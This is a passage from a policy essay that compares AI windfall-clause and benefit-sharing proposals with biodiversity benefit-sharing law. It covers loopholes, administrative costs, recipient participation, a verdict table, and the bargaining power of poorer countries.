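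O'Keefe and colleagues' argument about selling the AI business also has a gap. They assume that everyone already knows the business is worth trillions, and that the clause takes the same share of the sale price as it would of later profits. But a company could sell much earlier, before everyone knows what the business is worth.

Suppose an AI business has a 1% chance of earning profits with a present value of $10 trillion, and otherwise earns nothing. A buyer that has not signed the clause could value the business at $100 billion. If the clause would take half of the windfall, the business is worth $50 billion to the shareholders of a seller that has signed. Both sides therefore gain from a sale at $90 billion. The distributor has no claim on the buyer, and it gets nothing from the sale as long as the seller's total profit that year stays below $120 billion.

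A contract could prevent this by forbidding a sale unless the buyer also signs. Similarly, the European Union's rules on genetic resources already require users to pass on the relevant contract terms with the material. This is one of the more useful details to borrow from biodiversity law for an AI contract.

Non-signatories abroad are harder to deal with. The United States has stayed outside the biodiversity treaties, and a leading AI company in China could likewise decline to sign a windfall clause. O'Keefe and colleagues found some encouragement in Chinese company law, which requires companies to "bear social responsibilities". But nobody can enforce that provision, and they stress that none of them is an expert on Chinese law.

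### Running costs

Compliance with access and benefit-sharing rules probably costs companies more than provider countries receive in money. Van Vooren and Gevrenova (2026) blame much of this on the need to follow different rules in each country. A windfall clause should be far cheaper to administer, because the distributor would mainly read a few companies' accounts. If Nvidia signed and owed 1.4 billion dollars, the distributor could spend 14 million a year on lawyers and accountants, which is only 1% of the money.

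Under the illustrative brackets, the distributor would have no income until a signatory's profits passed 0.1% of GWP, but it would still need staff to monitor the signatories and defend the contract. The Cali Fund already has this problem. Germany, Norway, Britain and the European Union have paid for work to set up the system, according to the president's draft decision under the Convention on Biological Diversity. Germany and South Africa each hosted a meeting of the fund's steering committee, and one such meeting probably cost more than the 7,085 dollars the fund has received.

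Distributing a windfall could be expensive too. In O'Keefe and colleagues' 2060 example, an equal payment to ten billion people would be about 49 dollars each. If confirming each person's identity and sending the money cost 5 dollars per person a year, administration would take about a tenth of the total. Paying fewer people more money would lower that share, but someone would have to decide who qualifies.

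### Technology that others can hold back

The Convention on Biological Diversity promises technology on favourable terms, but cheaper terms apply only "where mutually agreed". Proposals to share computing power or advanced models risk repeating this weakness, while the windfall clause avoids it because it doesn't promise technology.

Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that export controls currently do more to slow the spread of AI resources such as advanced chips than to speed it up. But they also report that benefit-sharing partnerships could help leading states enforce these controls. For instance, a country might get time on American servers in return for keeping American chips away from others. That could be a good deal for the country, but it would limit others' access to AI.

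Wiaterek and Snoeij list four obstacles to wider sharing: national security, the lack of common rules on intellectual property and transparency, companies' weak incentives to serve poorer countries, and shortages of education and infrastructure in those countries. They ask how governments could ease the tension between sharing and safety, but leave the answer to later research.

A stricter promise might not help, because governments whose companies had to supply seabed mining technology stayed out of the treaty. Dennis and colleagues more practically suggest starting with digital infrastructure and AI applications for development. Cables, power lines and training courses raise few security concerns, but they would leave a country dependent on foreign models, so the most valuable part of the promise remains as easy to withhold as it was in 1992.

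### Recipients who arrive late

South Africa's research council patented the San's knowledge of the hoodia plant before anyone consulted the San. Under the AI proposals, poorer countries could similarly be asked to approve a scheme only after it had been designed.

O'Keefe and colleagues want everyone who benefits to have some voice. They suggest letting people elect some of the managers, giving international organisations influence over spending, or allowing individuals to challenge decisions in court. But all of these apply to a distributor that already exists. The contract is between the company and the distributor, and the recipients cannot reject its terms. When O'Keefe and colleagues invite further discussion of distribution, they name the public, civil society and AI companies, but not the governments of poorer countries.

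Dennis and colleagues pay more attention to this, and recommend including representatives of the countries a scheme would help. *International AI Institutions* cites a warning by Michael Veale and colleagues about a "paradox of participation", in which people from poorer countries get a seat but not the resources to use it. The treaties' history supports this warning. Poorer countries helped negotiate all the technology promises, but many of their delegations still have too few people to read the reports on whether rich countries kept those promises.

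Most of the proposals also postpone deciding how to divide the money, as biodiversity negotiators did when they opened the Cali Fund without a permanent formula. The draft decision from Yerevan does set interim shares, and it would let indigenous peoples and local communities receive money directly through institutions they choose, through their government, or through both, within the limits of national law.

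Delay can discourage payers as well as recipients. Vishaish Uppal of WWF-India told AFP that companies seemed most concerned about safeguards on how the Cali Fund would use their money, as The Straits Times reported. Others put more weight on the risk of paying twice, but a company would plausibly hesitate to pay a fund without knowing where the money was going.

O'Keefe and colleagues give a good reason to settle the rules early. They expect negotiations to be fairer while little money is at stake, because nobody yet has much to gain from a particular formula. They hoped a distributor would use the small early payments to settle the rules. But if those payments never come, serious negotiations might start only when hundreds of billions of dollars are at stake.

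### The verdicts

The table applies to the windfall clause, except for the technology row, which applies to proposals to share computing power and models. "Partly met" means the proposal has a safeguard that would probably work in some cases but leaves an important gap.

| Known failure | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Payment depends on a rare, distant success | Repeated | Almost nothing is due before record profits |
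| Voluntary payers do not pay | Partly met | Signatories are bound, but nobody has to sign |
| Disputes over what triggers payment | Avoided | Total profit replaces the tracing of samples or data |
| Escape through other companies | Partly met | The clause covers affiliates, but not new rivals or buyers |
| Administration absorbs the money | Partly met | Collection is cheap, but distribution may not be |
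| Conditions empty the technology promise | Repeated | Owners can refuse and governments can block exports |
| Recipients are absent from the design | Repeated | They may influence spending but cannot reject the terms |
| Distribution rules come later | Repeated | The authors offer sketches and no formula |

Two of the failures judged "repeated" would be fairly easy to fix. A group of countries could draft a formula before any company signs and take part in writing the contract. The dependence on a rare success would be harder to fix, because O'Keefe and colleagues rely on it to keep the expected cost low enough for directors to sign.

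### What the early authors saw for themselves

O'Keefe and colleagues reached several of the lessons of biodiversity law without mentioning it. Their proposal avoids tracing samples, and they also considered affiliates, legal costs and the value of practising with small sums.

*The Windfall Clause* also anticipates a problem similar to the double payments that companies fear from the Cali Fund. If a government taxed a windfall heavily, a signatory might have to pay both the tax and its contribution to the distributor. The report suggests that an independent body could decide whether a tax is fair and broad enough to replace all or part of that contribution. The Cali Fund still lacks a comparable way to decide whether a company that holds its certificate should also have to meet a national claim.

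Influenza manufacturers pay the WHO because they need its laboratories again next year. O'Keefe and colleagues come close to this lesson when they mention labels such as Fair Trade, which a company can use only while it follows the rules, and describe the windfall clause as part of the same tradition. But the distributor offers companies nothing they would lose if they stopped paying, except a good reputation. A company that had become almost the only supplier of advanced AI might not care much about its reputation.

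Other lessons do not apply to the AI proposals. A corporate pledge does not need a hundred national permit systems, and it would not stop a botanist from collecting specimens. Benefit-sharing in biodiversity law was also meant to encourage conservation, so people could fairly call it a failure if the money arrived but the forest was still lost. A windfall distributor only has to make people better off, which is still difficult but does not depend on changing how they use their land.

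### Where AI is the easier case

The strongest argument against comparing AI with biodiversity is that AI has a few very rich potential payers. Provider countries had to negotiate thousands of small deals over samples that were mostly worthless. Campaigners for a windfall clause might need to persuade only five or ten boards, and everyone would know which ones had refused. The influenza system suggests that having a small group of payers helps.

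The AI proposals also involve much larger sums. Van Vooren and Gevrenova count about 54 million dollars in total income that countries have reported from their access and benefit-sharing rules. Under the windfall formula, a single company with profits of 200 billion dollars would owe about 15 times that in one year. Even if the distributor lost half of this money, it would deliver more than biodiversity contracts have.

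These advantages depend on companies signing early. With few payers, one refusal could also remove most of the money, whereas the Cali Fund could lose any single company and still in principle raise a lot.

Enforcement could also be harder than in biodiversity law. A lawsuit abroad would have cost Ethiopia too much, so it did not sue a small, bankrupt Dutch company. A windfall distributor might have to sue the richest company in the world. The distributor would have a clearer contract and perhaps a better court, but the company could afford to spend far more on the case.

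### What could take the place of a permit?

A country that controls a rare plant can refuse to let a company collect it. Poorer countries have no comparable permit to withhold from an AI company, so they depend on its willingness to sign a benefit-sharing agreement. Wiaterek and Snoeij call for research into what bargaining power these countries do have, and there are at least four possible sources.

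Wiaterek and Snoeij think India could demand better terms because OpenAI and Google both want its customers. But a country that closes its market also hurts its own people. Ethiopia would lose a probably small payment by refusing a permit for a plant, but banning an AI service would deprive its hospitals and businesses of something they use every day. The threat of a ban therefore becomes less believable as AI becomes more useful.

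The companies' home government may also retaliate. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on large digital companies, and Canada dropped the tax the day before the first payments were due. A poorer country with a smaller market, acting alone, would find such pressure even harder to resist.

Data centres need copper, and their electronics contain metals such as tantalum, much of which comes from central Africa. Indonesia has shown that a country can use its minerals as leverage. It banned exports of unprocessed nickel in 2020, and companies, many of them Chinese, built smelters there. But Indonesia had the advantage of being the world's largest nickel producer, and it gained factories but no share of the profits from the batteries and steel that others make with the metal.

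An AI developer is also several steps removed from a mine. The ore goes to a smelter, then to component makers, then to a company that builds servers. A mining country can raise its price or ask for a local factory, but it would struggle to make the developer sign anything. Most poor countries do not dominate the supply of any important mineral anyway.

Communities with unsequenced microbes or rare recordings can set terms before they release them. Thomas argues that the value of a company such as Basecamp Research lies mostly in the data it has gathered, which attract investors long before there is a product. Its partners receive payment for collecting samples and a promise of later royalties, but no share of the value that investors see in the data. If Thomas is right, a stake in the company, like the one Variant Bio promises its participants, could be worth more to the partners than this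 arrangement.

Thomas also thinks the Cali Fund weakens this bargaining power, because a company can pay into a common pool without asking the people who supplied the data. That is a loss for a community with something rare. But communities whose sequences are already public have little left to withhold, and a working pool would give them more than they get now.

Leading AI states may want other countries to accept common limits on dangerous AI, and Dennis and colleagues suggest that they could offer access to benefits in return. A poor country without advanced AI has little to give up, but its agreement could still matter if a developer might otherwise move a data centre there to escape the rules. The country also has a vote in international bodies. American aid to a country rose sharply when it joined the UN Security Council, so governments seem willing to pay for votes, although the extra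 aid tends to stop when the country leaves the council.

The United States has more leverage over the leading American AI companies than any poor country does, because they operate under its laws. Its politicians have started to discuss using that leverage to benefit Americans. *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron 2026) describes Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for a 50% federal stake in major AI companies, worth about 7 trillion dollars. If Congress adopted it, the government would own half of any major AI company that had promised part of its profits to the rest of the world, and would have a strong reason to oppose the payments.

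The ozone fund offers a more hopeful precedent for countries that have little to bargain with. China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol until rich countries agreed to pay. The prospect of many more refrigerators in both countries gave them bargaining power that small countries lacked, but the fund they helped create also paid for projects in much smaller developing countries. A similar group of large countries could refuse to join AI safety rules until every poorer country gets a share of AI's benefits. This would work only if the larger countries kept refusing until the others were included, and India could just as easily settle for data centres of its own.
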